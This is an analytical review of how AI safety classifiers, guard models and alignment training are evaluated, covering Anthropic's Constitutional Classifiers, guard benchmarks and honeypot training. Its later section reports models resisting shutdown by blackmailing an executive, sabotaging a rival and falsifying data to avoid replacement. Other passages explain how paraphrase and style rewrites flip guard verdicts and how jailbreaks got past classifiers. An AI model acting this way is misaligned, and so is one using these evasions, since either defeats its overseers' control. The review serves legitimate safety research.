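| Ji, worse panel | 24 | 4.2 | −2.5 | 120 |
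| Singh, GEPA on arithmetic | 30 | 6.7 (one run) | −28.4 | 50 |

These tuning scores all come from 32 or fewer examples, and no study varied only the number of examples, so the case for a larger tuning set is mainly statistical. In most of Mitra and Mahmud's tasks, a new prompt changed whether the solver was right on roughly a quarter of the test examples. At that rate, the standard error of a measured gain is about 10 points with 25 examples and 2.5 points with 400. Gains of 5 points on 20 or 30 examples are therefore mostly noise, but the much larger gains in the research-agent study were at least partly real.

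Trying more candidates worsens overfitting if the optimizer uses a noisy score to pick the winner. But TextGrad improved when it had eight rewrites to choose from, because a model chose the one that best followed the feedback, without looking at scores.

Noise in the judge also matters, but averaging it out may not be enough. When Lumer and colleagues scored every answer three times, results varied less between runs, but the gain on new topics didn't increase. The kind of feedback made more difference. An optimizer given separate comments on each aspect of a citation gained 7.5 points on new topics, while one given only a total score gained 4.0 points on validation but lost 2.1 on new topics. Each figure averages only two runs.

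A long prompt is a warning sign of overfitting, but shortening a prompt doesn't by itself make it general. In the research-agent study, the two longest prompt sets did worse on validation than the one they were meant to improve. But in Fu and colleagues' experiments, a third optimizer produced prompts of 131 tokens, shorter than TextReg's, and scored only 43.9% on the seven-object puzzles.

How much of the gain survives depends on what changes between the tuning data and the test data. The research agent gained 11.2 points on fresh questions about its training topics and still gained 7.9 on new topics. Much of the advice remained useful because citation rules apply to any topic. But TextGrad's gain disappeared when the task went from three objects to seven. For a safety policy, new topics from the same prompt generator may be a mild test, as new topics were for the research agent.

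## Constitutional Classifiers: synthetic training data and real user traffic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used a written policy to generate training data for guard models, then measured how often those models refused real users' requests. The first version refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service.

The guard models are meant to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They mainly target universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards on nearly every question in a subject.

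### From a list of rules to two classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls its safety policy a constitution. It lists content to block, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals, and content to allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. In the chemical-weapons version, the allowed list has more than 100 entries. Some are crimes unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, because these classifiers are meant to catch only chemical-weapons content.

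The team turned the constitution into classifiers in four steps:

1. A language model without safety training wrote prompts covering the categories, then wrote harmful and harmless responses to them. Another model removed any refusals.
2. Software varied these examples while keeping their meaning. It translated and paraphrased them, for instance, or rewrote them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. The team added harmless prompts and responses collected from contractors. It did not use production traffic for this.
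4. The team fine-tuned two language models on the result. The input classifier reads the user's prompt, and the output classifier reads the response as the assistant writes it.

After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete response will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the response stops and cannot resume. A single high estimate anywhere in a long, harmless answer is therefore enough to cause a false positive. To prepare the classifier for this, the team gradually changed the score used in training:

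score = (1 − ω) × current estimate + ω × highest estimate so far

The weight ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. Early on, each estimate counts separately, which keeps training stable. By the end, one high estimate raises the score for the rest of the response, as it would in use.

### From 44% of traffic to 1.74%

The team designed the prototype to be strict. In a program that paid people to break it, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. But requests for help with weapons are very rare, so almost all the prototype's refusals on Claude.ai must have been false positives. Strict thresholds explain some of them. Distribution shift may explain others, but measuring how many would require knowing the prototype's false-positive rate on fresh synthetic prompts.

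The false-positive rate on Claude.ai traffic fell to about 1.74% with an improved method and the original rules. The team had added many more harmless categories, chosen new thresholds, used more training data, varied it in more ways and changed the training settings. Because the team made these changes together, the drop can't be attributed to any one of them.

A separate experiment on the chemical-weapons classifiers does isolate the effect of the harmless categories. Sharma and colleagues removed the synthetic data generated from the allowed list but kept the harmless examples from contractors. Robustness to attacks was more than 40% higher with the allowed-list data than without it. A classifier that can't tell harmless chemistry from dangerous chemistry needs a higher threshold to stay within a limit on false positives, so it misses more attacks.

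In preliminary work, the team also looked for harmless categories that the classifier refused too often, added them to the constitution and retrained. The homework team similarly added an exemption for first-aid questions. But here, each new category is used to generate many varied training examples, so the correction is less likely to be limited to the prompts that revealed the problem.

This only works for categories that somebody notices. Anthropic warns users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its filters can react to git commit hashes, the strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program's code. Programmers often paste these hashes into conversations, but a list of harmless topics is unlikely to include them.

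The evidence that the improved system still stopped attacks is weaker than the evidence on refusals. Sharma and colleagues replayed a 10% sample of prompts from the earlier program, and fewer succeeded against the improved system than against the prototype. But people had written those prompts to beat the prototype, and the team acknowledges that the results may not be fully representative.

### An increase of 0.38 points under narrower rules

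The best-known refusal figure comes from a different system, whose classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly sampled Claude.ai conversations. The team wrote a constitution for this system that covers only chemical weapons and fine-tuned both classifiers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model.

The 0.38-point figure isn't a further improvement on 1.74%, because the rules cover less and the figure excludes refusals that the assistant would have made without the classifiers.

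The 0.38-percentage-point increase in refusals amounts to 19 conversations out of 5,000. According to Anthropic's research summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the increase was not statistically significant, but that doesn't mean it was zero. If the team ran the classifiers on the same responses used for the comparison, the classifiers could only add refusals, and 19 extra refusals would imply a true increase of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points.

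### Which data determined the thresholds

Each classifier has its own threshold. The team tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while meeting three limits on false positives. Two limits used WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations used as a stand-in for production traffic. The classifiers could raise the refusal rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on the longer conversations, and the system could refuse at most 5% of the single-message ones. The third limit was a 5-point increase on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

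| Data | Role |
|---|---|
| Synthetic prompts and responses, with harmless examples from contractors | Training |
| Attack dataset, built around ten questions about chemical weapons | Choosing thresholds |
| WildChat and OR-Bench | Limiting false positives when choosing thresholds |
| 5,681 held-out attacks | Testing the block rate, and possibly choosing thresholds |
| 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | Testing false positives |

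The Claude.ai sample had no part in this procedure, so it is a fair test of the chosen thresholds. However, the sample may have influenced which version of the classifiers the team chose, because Sharma and colleagues advise including real traffic in evaluation sets and don't say whether they had scored earlier versions on these conversations. Even if the team had picked, from ten equally good versions, the one that refused least on this sample, the reported increase would be only about 0.13 points too low.

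The 5,681 attacks were held out from training, since they use transformations absent from the training data, but they may have informed the choice of thresholds. Sharma and colleagues describe them as a subset of the attack dataset, and say they chose the thresholds on "our jailbreaking dataset" without mentioning that they excluded this subset.

If they did, the block rate would be slightly too high. The classifiers raised the share of attacks blocked from 14% to more than 95%. At that rate, a score on 5,681 independent attacks has a standard error of about 0.27 points, so even the best of 1,000 unrelated threshold pairs would score less than 1 point too high. The attacks aren't independent, because they are all versions of the same ten questions. If they carried only as much information as 500 independent attacks, the score could be as much as 3 points too high. Both errors are much smaller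 than the improvement of about 80 points.

The test would also be weaker evidence about new attacks. The two thresholds determine how much of the blocking each classifier does, and the team would have chosen the balance that worked best on these particular transformations. The result would still be evidence that the training carried over to unfamiliar attacks, but not that the thresholds did.

It is not entirely clear which attacks the 95% covers. Sharma and colleagues attribute it to held-out attacks, but Anthropic's summary refers to 10,000 synthetic prompts, nearly twice as many as in the held-out subset. Some of the attacks behind the figure may therefore have relied on transformations used in training.

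The held-out attacks were also an easier test for the output classifier, which did better on them than on the ordinary ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest two reasons. The new transformations changed the prompts, which the output classifier doesn't read. The attacks also tended to make the assistant's answers worse, which may have made those answers look more suspicious.

Unlike a fixed set of attacks, people can adapt to the classifiers. In a public trial in February 2025, the system withstood participants' attacks for five days before one team found a universal jailbreak.

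### Chemistry questions behind the average

A low refusal rate across all traffic can hide a high one for a particular group of users. The chemical-weapons classifiers had a false-positive rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% on graduate-level chemistry questions from GPQA.

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is about graduate-level chemistry, and the classifiers block 26% of those. These blocks would add only 0.026 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. A sample of 5,000 conversations would contain about five such conversations, with one or two blocked. The overall rate would look fine even though the classifiers were blocking about a quarter of graduate-level chemistry conversations.

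GPQA consists of exam questions, so real chemists might see a different rate. Sharma and colleagues also tested 1,000 WildChat conversations about chemistry. The assistant refused 3.6% of them, and the classifiers blocked another 3.4%, about nine times the share they added on general traffic. The researchers had also used WildChat to help set the classifiers' thresholds, so the rate could be higher on chemistry conversations from other sources.

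Sharma and colleagues attribute the GPQA result mainly to the classifiers' limited ability to understand difficult chemistry. They compared classifiers of different sizes with robustness fixed at 20%, and found that larger ones generally had fewer false positives on both tests. This is evidence that size helps, but 20% is far below the 95% of attacks that the full system blocked. The experiment doesn't show how large a classifier would have to be to block that many attacks without refusing many graduate-level questions.

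Distribution shift is another plausible cause. Most of the chemistry on the allowed list is everyday or school material, such as baking, cleaning products and high-school lab work. MMLU's chemistry questions resemble that material more than GPQA's do. Adding harmless research chemistry to the constitution and retraining at the same size would help separate the two explanations.

### The January 2026 successor

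*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic. The system starts with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the numbers the assistant computes internally as it reads and writes. The probe checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier that reads the prompt and the response together. The final score combines both classifiers' scores, with a weight of 0.55 on the probe's and 0.45 on the larger classifier's. About one in 110 of the exchanges sent to the larger classifier ends in a refusal, so the probe can be sensitive without turning away many users.

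The figure comes from a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic starting on December 1, 2025. The classifiers ran in the background (shadow deployment).

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* presents the new refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%, but the new rate is a share of queries and the original is a share of conversations, which can each contain several queries. If each conversation had five queries and no more than one refusal, refusing 0.05% of queries would affect 0.25% of conversations. The new rules also cover more than chemical weapons.

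Cunningham and colleagues provide a closer comparison by building their own version of the original design and measuring it on production traffic too.

| System | Queries refused in production | Serious vulnerabilities found | Test queries by people trying to break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design, rebuilt | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| One classifier for prompt and response together | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
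| Two classifiers in sequence | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

On these figures, the final system refuses about a third fewer queries than the original design, not 87% fewer. It refuses slightly more than the two intermediate systems, and its main advantage over them is that it takes less compute to run.

The final system also had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities per query, but the counts are small. At the original design's rate, testers would have found between three and four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The comparison with the two-classifier system is even less conclusive, because at that system's rate, testers would have found fewer than two on average.

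Some of the refused queries may have been harmful. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, while Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. The difference mattered little for a prototype that refused 44% of traffic, but at a rate of 0.05%, genuine attempts to get dangerous information could make up a noticeable part of the refusals.

The team set the thresholds for the first two systems in the table so that each would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real conversations. Both refused less than that in production. WildChat therefore gave a conservative estimate of refusals on Claude's own traffic, even though the classifiers were trained on synthetic data.

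In one experiment, the team tuned on its test set. It combined pairs of classifiers and chose the weight for each pair that let through the fewest attacks in about 7,000 test exchanges. This gives the combinations an unfair advantage over single classifiers. The advantage is probably small for the pair that combines the probe with the larger classifier, since there was only one weight to choose and equal weights did nearly as well. The test exchanges also came from people whose attacks had never been used in training, so the classifiers couldn't benefit from learning those people's habits.

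Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying only on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting and recommend regular testing by people. They also suggest that training data closer to production traffic could produce better classifiers.

### Broader rules in 2026

Refusal rates also depend on how much the rules cover. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it extended the classifiers to cover most requests about biology and chemistry, along with cybersecurity. Blocked requests now went to a less capable Claude model instead of being refused. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* cites tests by the evaluation company Vals AI in which nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions were refused.

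Most of these blocks were intentional, unlike the false positives on GPQA. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic blocked almost all biology at first so that it could release the model for other uses while it worked on a narrower classifier. It then rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for feedback, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In its testing, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%.

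That average has the same limitation as the earlier ones. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports the 85% for harmless questions about basic biology and medicine. Requests about life sciences research and development still go to a less capable model, so a student would notice the improvement much more than a professional biologist would.

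## Guard models tested on newly written prompts

Anthropic could check its classifiers on conversations with its own users, but a team that downloads a guard model usually has only benchmark scores to go by. The model may have been trained on the published prompts behind those scores. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared ten public guard models on published prompts and on 145 newly written ones.

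Every guard scored lower on the new prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the published prompts, 91.0%, but scored 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B dropped the least, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Young suggests that the cause may be contamination, meaning that the guards' training data included the published prompts.

### The score of a guard that flags nothing

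The two sets contain very different shares of harmful prompts. A guard should block 135 of the 145 new prompts and allow 10. The 1,300 published prompts appear to include 800 harmful and 500 harmless ones. A guard that never flags anything would therefore score

500 / 1,300 = 38.5% on the published prompts and 10 / 145 = 6.9% on the new ones.

A guard that flags nothing would lose 31.6 points of accuracy, and one that flags everything would gain the same amount, even though each treats every prompt the same way.

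The split of the published prompts is uncertain because Young's table of sources doesn't add up. Its rows sum to 1,545 prompts, 610 of them harmless, but the stated totals are 1,445 and 510. The figures of 800 and 500 follow from the stated totals. If the extra 100 harmless prompts were in the published set, the silent guard's drop would be 36 points.

One of the ten guards, a community version of LlamaGuard-7B, caught only 4.5% of all harmful prompts. Young's table of accuracy drops omits it, but a chart of all ten guards includes a 31-point drop that matches none of the other nine. A guard that flagged nothing would have almost exactly the same drop in accuracy.

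Young also gives each guard's accuracy on all harmful and all harmless prompts, which makes it possible to estimate how many harmful prompts it caught in each set. Qwen3Guard-8B got 49 of the 145 new prompts right. If those included all ten harmless prompts, it caught 39 of the 135 harmful ones, or 29%. If they included none, it caught 36%. The same calculation for four other guards gives these ranges:

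| Guard | Drop in accuracy (points) | Published harmful prompts caught | New harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 27.8 | 32–34% | 24–32% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 46–53% |

Qwen3Guard-8B caught far fewer of the new harmful prompts. But LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about as few as before, so nearly all of its 26-point drop comes from the different mix of prompts.

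Young gives a margin of error of 8.2 points for scores on the new prompts. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's drop is within that margin, and Qwen3Guard-8B's is far outside it. The true margin may be wider, because 75 of the 145 prompts belong to two categories, requests framed as research and requests framed as business.

Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's steady score isn't necessarily a good sign. It blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%, so Young's software apparently found no clear verdict for the remaining 38%. In 11.1% of its responses, the guard answered the prompt like a chatbot instead of classifying it.

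### Whether contamination explains the drop

Contamination could explain why Qwen3Guard-8B did so much worse, but Young acknowledges that the experiment can't prove it. The new prompts also differ in style, presenting a request as part of a plausible job, while many of the published ones ask openly for something harmful. One of Young's examples is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" A guard that allows this question may be applying its own policy correctly. Young reports high agreement between annotators on the new prompts (a kappa of 0.89), but they could agree with each other and still use a different standard for what is harmful than Alibaba or IBM.

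Publication alone doesn't make a prompt easy to catch. Young counted 291 prompts that at least seven of the ten guards got wrong. The whole test set had only 145 new prompts, so at least 146 of the 291 came from published collections. Across all ten guards, the error rate was 57% on one published collection of real jailbreaks, compared with 9% to 28% on the categories of JailbreakBench, a standard benchmark. These results are only weak evidence against contamination in Qwen3Guard-8B, which caught about 90% of the published harmful prompts.

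Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, provide more direct evidence that style matters. They had a small language model paraphrase chatbot responses and checked whether six guards changed their verdicts. Depending on the guard, 36% to 75% of the responses it had confidently rated unsafe had at least one paraphrase that it rated safe. Confidently safe verdicts changed much less often under ordinary paraphrasing. But when the researchers rewrote responses in styles such as legalese or pirate talk, the share of safe verdicts that flipped rose from 0.06% to 18.9% for one guard. These tests used responses, not prompts, and the model that wrote the ordinary paraphrases also judged whether they kept the original meaning.

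### What a cleaner comparison would hold fixed

A cleaner comparison would use the same share of harmful prompts in both sets, or report catch rates and false-positive rates separately. It would match the new prompts to the published ones in topic, style and difficulty, as GSM1k was designed to do for math problems. The same people would label both sets under the guard's policy, without knowing which prompts were new. The main remaining difference would be whether the guard could have seen the prompts in training.

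Researchers can also train the guard themselves, so that they know what it has seen. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and trained simple classifiers on a language model's internal activations, which the probe in Anthropic's newer system also uses. Performance was measured by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. With Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, and 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn for testing. Across the four language models tested, the AUC fell by between 0.080 and 0.165.

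The test prompts were separate from the classifier's training prompts in both cases, though near-duplicates within a dataset may have helped the classifier. A large drop can therefore occur without the kind of contamination Young suspects.

The split between malicious and harmless datasets doesn't explain Fomin's result either, because accuracy still fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompts. Many of the datasets contain only one kind, so a classifier could do well on them just by recognizing where a prompt came from. Another classifier identified the source dataset 96.6% of the time. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none eliminated the drop in accuracy.

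A new test set can also change the task. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that a detector called protectai-v2 had an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlapped with public data and 0.000 on 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench. The paper treats this drop as evidence of memorization. But the detector's makers trained it to find prompt injections, and the harmful prompts in JailbreakBench are mostly plain requests for harmful content. Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector and found that it caught 0% of harmful requests. The detector may never have been able to do this task, whether or not it had memorized the other benchmark.

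Researchers with access to the training data can check for contamination directly. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports that training data overlapped with at least 21.3% of the prompts in one test set and 3.2% of those in another. A team could then compare a guard's accuracy on the overlapping prompts with its accuracy on similar prompts it had not seen.

### Training against one family of attacks

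A model can also do well on new attacks of a familiar kind but badly on other kinds. *The Three-Axis Audit Problem in Iterative LLM Safety Hardening*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, studies a loop in which an automated attacker and the model it attacks improve together. Within three rounds, the attacker's success rate fell to levels the researchers consider safe. But models trained against a single family of attacks still failed at double-digit rates on attacks from other families.

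The attacker also changes from round to round, so the attacks' low success rate is probably not because the model memorized a fixed list of prompts. The model seems to have learned to resist one family of attacks in general, so testing it on a sealed set of new attacks from that family would not have revealed the problem.

The researchers then trained models against several attack families at once and varied the share of harmless data in the training mix. They audited each model on direct safety, on refusals of harmless requests and on robustness across attack families. No mix produced a model that passed all three audits. If only two audits had been used, models that the researchers call non-robust would have passed under two of the three pairs. The researchers recommend reporting all three results and listing the attack families that a model was certified against.

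### Guards trained only on synthetic data

Anthropic trained its classifiers on synthetic data combined with harmless examples from contractors. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) trained small guard models on synthetic data alone, with 1,000 examples for each of four tasks. Two tasks involved rules for customer-service chatbots, one on handling repeated messages and one on keeping employees' locations private. The other two involved checking whether an AI agent's plan follows its instructions and whether a text contains health advice.

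GPT-5-mini produced the training data in four steps:

1. It read the task description and a few unlabeled examples, then listed ways in which cases could vary.
2. It chose one variation and a label, and wrote a borderline case to fit them.
3. One copy of the model argued for the label, and two other copies judged whether it was right.
4. If the judges did not both accept the label, the model revised the case in response to their objections. It discarded cases that kept failing.

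The debate made a large difference. In one experiment, a guard's accuracy on human-annotated data was 85% with the debate and 58% without it.

Mazza and Levi made a synthetic test set for each task by a similar procedure, but with separate seed examples and variations, and a person checked every case. The separate seeds make it unlikely that a guard could score well just by remembering training examples, and the human check should catch wrong labels. But the privacy violations and health advice in the test cases still come from the same method, and a correctly labeled case can be unrealistic. The score on this test is therefore something like the middle score in the homework example, the one on fresh synthetic prompts.

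They also tested the guards on human-annotated cases. The table shows accuracy for GPT-4.1-nano before and after training on the synthetic data.

| Task | Human-annotated test | Synthetic test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated messages | 52% → 96% | 60% → 93% |
| Employee privacy | 70% → 87% | 85% → 98% |
| Agent plans | 52% → 93% | 53% → 98% |
| Health advice | 80% → 89% | 91% → 99% |

The guard's gains from training were about as large on human-annotated cases as on synthetic ones, but the synthetic scores themselves were less reliable. For privacy and health advice, the trained guard's accuracy was 10 or 11 points higher on the synthetic test than on human-annotated cases.

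Training on synthetic data probably didn't cause that difference. Seven models that had not trained on this data also scored 13 points higher on average on the synthetic health test, the same average difference as the three trained guards, so the synthetic test was easier. On the plan task, however, the trained guards scored 4 to 6 points higher on the synthetic test, while the other models scored 8 points lower on average. The guards may have learned some patterns specific to the generator on this task, although with 124 synthetic cases, part of the difference could be chance.

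GPT-5-mini had the largest gap on health advice, scoring 94% on the synthetic test and 73% on the human-annotated one. It also wrote the training cases and judged their labels, so the synthetic test may partly reflect what the model itself classifies as health advice.

The human-annotated cases aren't production traffic. For the plan task, an annotator introduced mistakes into copies of 82 AI-written plans. Of the 112 privacy cases, 22 came from an existing benchmark and the researchers added the rest. The seed examples for health advice came from the same benchmark as the test cases, so the training data may have resembled the test cases more closely than a company's training data would resemble its production traffic.

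### ToxicChat and later results on real prompts

*ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was an early test on real users' prompts. It used 10,166 prompts that people had sent to a public demo of the chatbot Vicuna over two weeks in 2023, about 7% of which were toxic. OpenAI's moderation tool caught 11.7% of the toxic prompts, for an F1 of 0.21, and Google's Perspective API caught 2.7%.

The researchers then trained the same small language model on different datasets and tested each version on ToxicChat. The version trained on ToxiGen, a set of machine-generated statements, had an F1 of 0.31. Training on six earlier datasets combined raised it to 0.43, and training on ToxicChat's own training half raised it to 0.72. This is a cleaner comparison than Young's because the model and the test set stayed the same. But Lin and colleagues split the prompts at random, so both halves come from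 the same two weeks and may contain variants of the same popular jailbreaks. The model might therefore score below 0.72 on later traffic.

ToxicChat remained difficult for many newer guards. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports ToxicChat F1 scores of 0.51 for an NVIDIA guard and 0.26 for Meta's Llama Guard 4. In *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard scores a perfect F1 on HarmBench but 0.70 on ToxicChat.

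As with the Bluesky posts, much of that last difference could come from the mix of prompts, since HarmBench contains only harmful ones. A guard that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of harmless prompts would have an F1 of 0.92 if half the prompts were violations, but 0.70 if only 7% were.

Comparing different guards on one test set avoids this problem. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) trained one guard design separately on three datasets and tested each version on all three. The table shows F1 scores.

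| Training data | Aegis 2.0 test | WildGuard test | ToxicChat test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| WildGuard | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.69 |
| ToxicChat | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

Each version did best on the test set that matched its training data. Training on real prompts raised F1 on ToxicChat by about 14 points but lowered it on the other two sets. Real prompts from one chatbot therefore can't replace prompts from the system that a guard will protect.

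### Attempts to make synthetic data more like real prompts

Ilin and colleagues at Apple used synthetic data to try to improve a small guard's score on ToxicChat, a test made of real users' prompts. They had language models paraphrase and expand prompts from public datasets, including ToxicChat. With 100,000 synthetic prompts, the guard's F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.49 to 0.59, but with a million from the same generator, it was 0.55. On WildGuard, F1 rose from 0.78 to 0.86 as the number of synthetic prompts increased from 100,000 to a million.

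Filtering the synthetic prompts worked better. Ilin and colleagues converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and kept only synthetic prompts whose embeddings were close to those of real examples. F1 on ToxicChat rose from 0.55 to 0.77, even though the guard trained on fewer prompts. They call the real examples validation data, but the original ToxicChat has only a training half and a test half. If the examples came from the test half, the filter selected training data that resembled the test, and 0.77 is too high an estimate of how well the guard handles new prompts.

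They also trained the generator to write prompts that were hard for the guard to classify, then trained the guard on those prompts. This lowered the guard's F1 on ToxicChat from 0.69 to 0.57 after the generator's initial fine-tuning, and to 0.47 after two rounds in which the generator was rewarded for difficulty. The generator had learned to write unsafe prompts when it should have written safe ones, and the reverse. A guard that classified such a prompt correctly was marked wrong, so the generator was rewarded and the guard then trained on the wrong label.

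Synthetic data was more successful at preparing a guard for new formats. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) started with a small version of Qwen3Guard that had an F1 of 0.75 on ToxicChat but only 0.10 on logs of AI agents' actions. They had a language model turn 1,000 cases from public datasets into conversations and agent logs, then trained the guard on all the versions. Its F1 rose to 0.66 on the agent logs but stayed at 0.75 on ToxicChat, even though some of the training cases came from ToxicChat.

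## Training Claude on scenarios that resemble the evaluation

Anthropic has also used synthetic data to train Claude itself, including scenarios modeled closely on a safety test that earlier versions had failed. This nearly eliminated misconduct on that test but did not improve Claude's results on a broader assessment. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes these experiments and another in which training on a much smaller dataset of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas improved results on both the test and the broader assessment.

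### The test that earlier models failed

The test consists of honeypot scenarios, staged situations that give a model a chance to misbehave. The best-known one comes from Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*. The model plays Alex, an AI that handles email at a fictional company and whose goal is to serve American interests. It learns from the emails that an executive named Kyle will shut it down that afternoon and replace it with a system that has different goals, and that Kyle is having an affair. The researchers tried to make blackmail look like the only way out, for example by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the CEO was unreachable.

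Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in 96% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%, and several other companies' models had similar rates. Anthropic later added scenarios in which the model can sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. Kutasov and colleagues report a misalignment rate, the share of runs in which the model took the harmful action, averaged over the three kinds of scenario. Sonnet 4's rate was 22% before any further training.

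### Near-copies of the test

Claude wrote tens of thousands of training scenarios with the same structure as the test, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. Kutasov and colleagues collected responses to these scenarios, used a language model to remove those in which the AI misbehaved, and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the rest, or 30 million tokens. This only reduced the misalignment rate from 22% to 15%. Filtering with the model that scored responses in Claude's regular training worked even less well.

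The reasons given in the responses mattered more. For the next version, the researchers generated responses with an extra instruction in the system prompt, then deleted the instruction before training so that Claude would learn to respond this way without being told to. The best instruction described an AI that thinks carefully about its role, opposes deception, argues openly against unjust rules and leaves the final decision to humans.

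In one of the resulting responses, the AI could falsify performance data to avoid being replaced. It calls the comparison with its rival unfair, but refuses to change the records and plans to raise the problem through proper channels. In responses generated without the instruction, the AI also refused, but discussed ethics less. Training on the more reflective responses cut the misalignment rate to about 3%, and increasing the dataset to about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%.

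The difference between 15% and 3% probably isn't due to the amount of data. When Kutasov and colleagues repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 examples in each dataset, the results were similar.

### No gain on the held-out assessment

The researchers also tested the trained models with Anthropic's automated alignment assessment. A language model acting as an auditor plays the user, invents tool outputs and tries to get the tested model to misbehave. A language model then scores the transcript. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes a version with about 600 starting instructions, each run three times. The training experiments used an older version.

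Training on near-copies of the honeypots did not improve performance on this assessment. The trained models did well on honeypot scenarios that were not in their training data, so memorization can't be the explanation. They had learned to behave well in one kind of situation, much like the models trained against a single family of attacks. A sealed set of new honeypots from the same generator would therefore have shown the same large gain.

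In the homework example's terms, this failure is due to distribution shift, not to adaptive overfitting.

### Advice to users facing a dilemma

Kutasov and colleagues then trained Sonnet 4 on conversations in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI only gives advice. In one, attackers now move faster than a power grid's analysts, so its security architect asks whether to let automated defenses affect more of the network without human approval. Claude asks what caused an earlier automated outage and suggests letting software act alone only when the effects are small and easy to reverse, but it declines to choose a threshold.

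Training on three million tokens of such conversations produced the same gain as training on 85 million tokens of near-copies. The resulting model also had the best overall score for misaligned behavior on the held-out assessment. The assessment could therefore detect an improvement, so insensitivity can't fully explain why the honeypot training produced none.

The advice data came from a pipeline built around Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. This is a different document from the classifier rules that Anthropic also calls a constitution. The pipeline had six steps:

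1. Divide the constitution into sections that different prompts can address.
2. Write scenarios in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft a prompt for each scenario.
4. Review and rewrite the prompt, for instance to remove details that a real user wouldn't include.
5. Generate a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Have Claude compare the response with the relevant section of the constitution and rewrite it to fit better.

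Kutasov and colleagues removed individual steps to see which ones mattered. The misalignment rate was 2% without step 4, within the margin of error of the full pipeline's rate, and 19% without step 6.

| Training data for Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misalignment rate on honeypots |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Near-copies, filtered for good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies with reasoning about values | About 30 million | 3% |
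| Larger set of near-copies with reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice | 3 million | 1% |
| Advice without the final rewrite | About 3 million | 19% |

The last row shows that advice barely helped without the final rewrite, so its advantage over near-copies doesn't come only from being unlike the test. The rewritten answers may also have been better training material. A fairer comparison would put the honeypot responses through the same rewriting step and then run both models on the held-out assessment.

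The advice data also resembled the test more than its different format suggests. The pipeline began with a summary of the behavior that worried Anthropic, a willingness to take extreme action to advance one's own interests. Many users in the data could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or avoiding oversight, and the AI faces the same dilemma in a honeypot. The experiment shows that what Claude learned from giving advice carried over to taking action, but both involved a similar moral problem.

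### Documents about the constitution and stories about AIs

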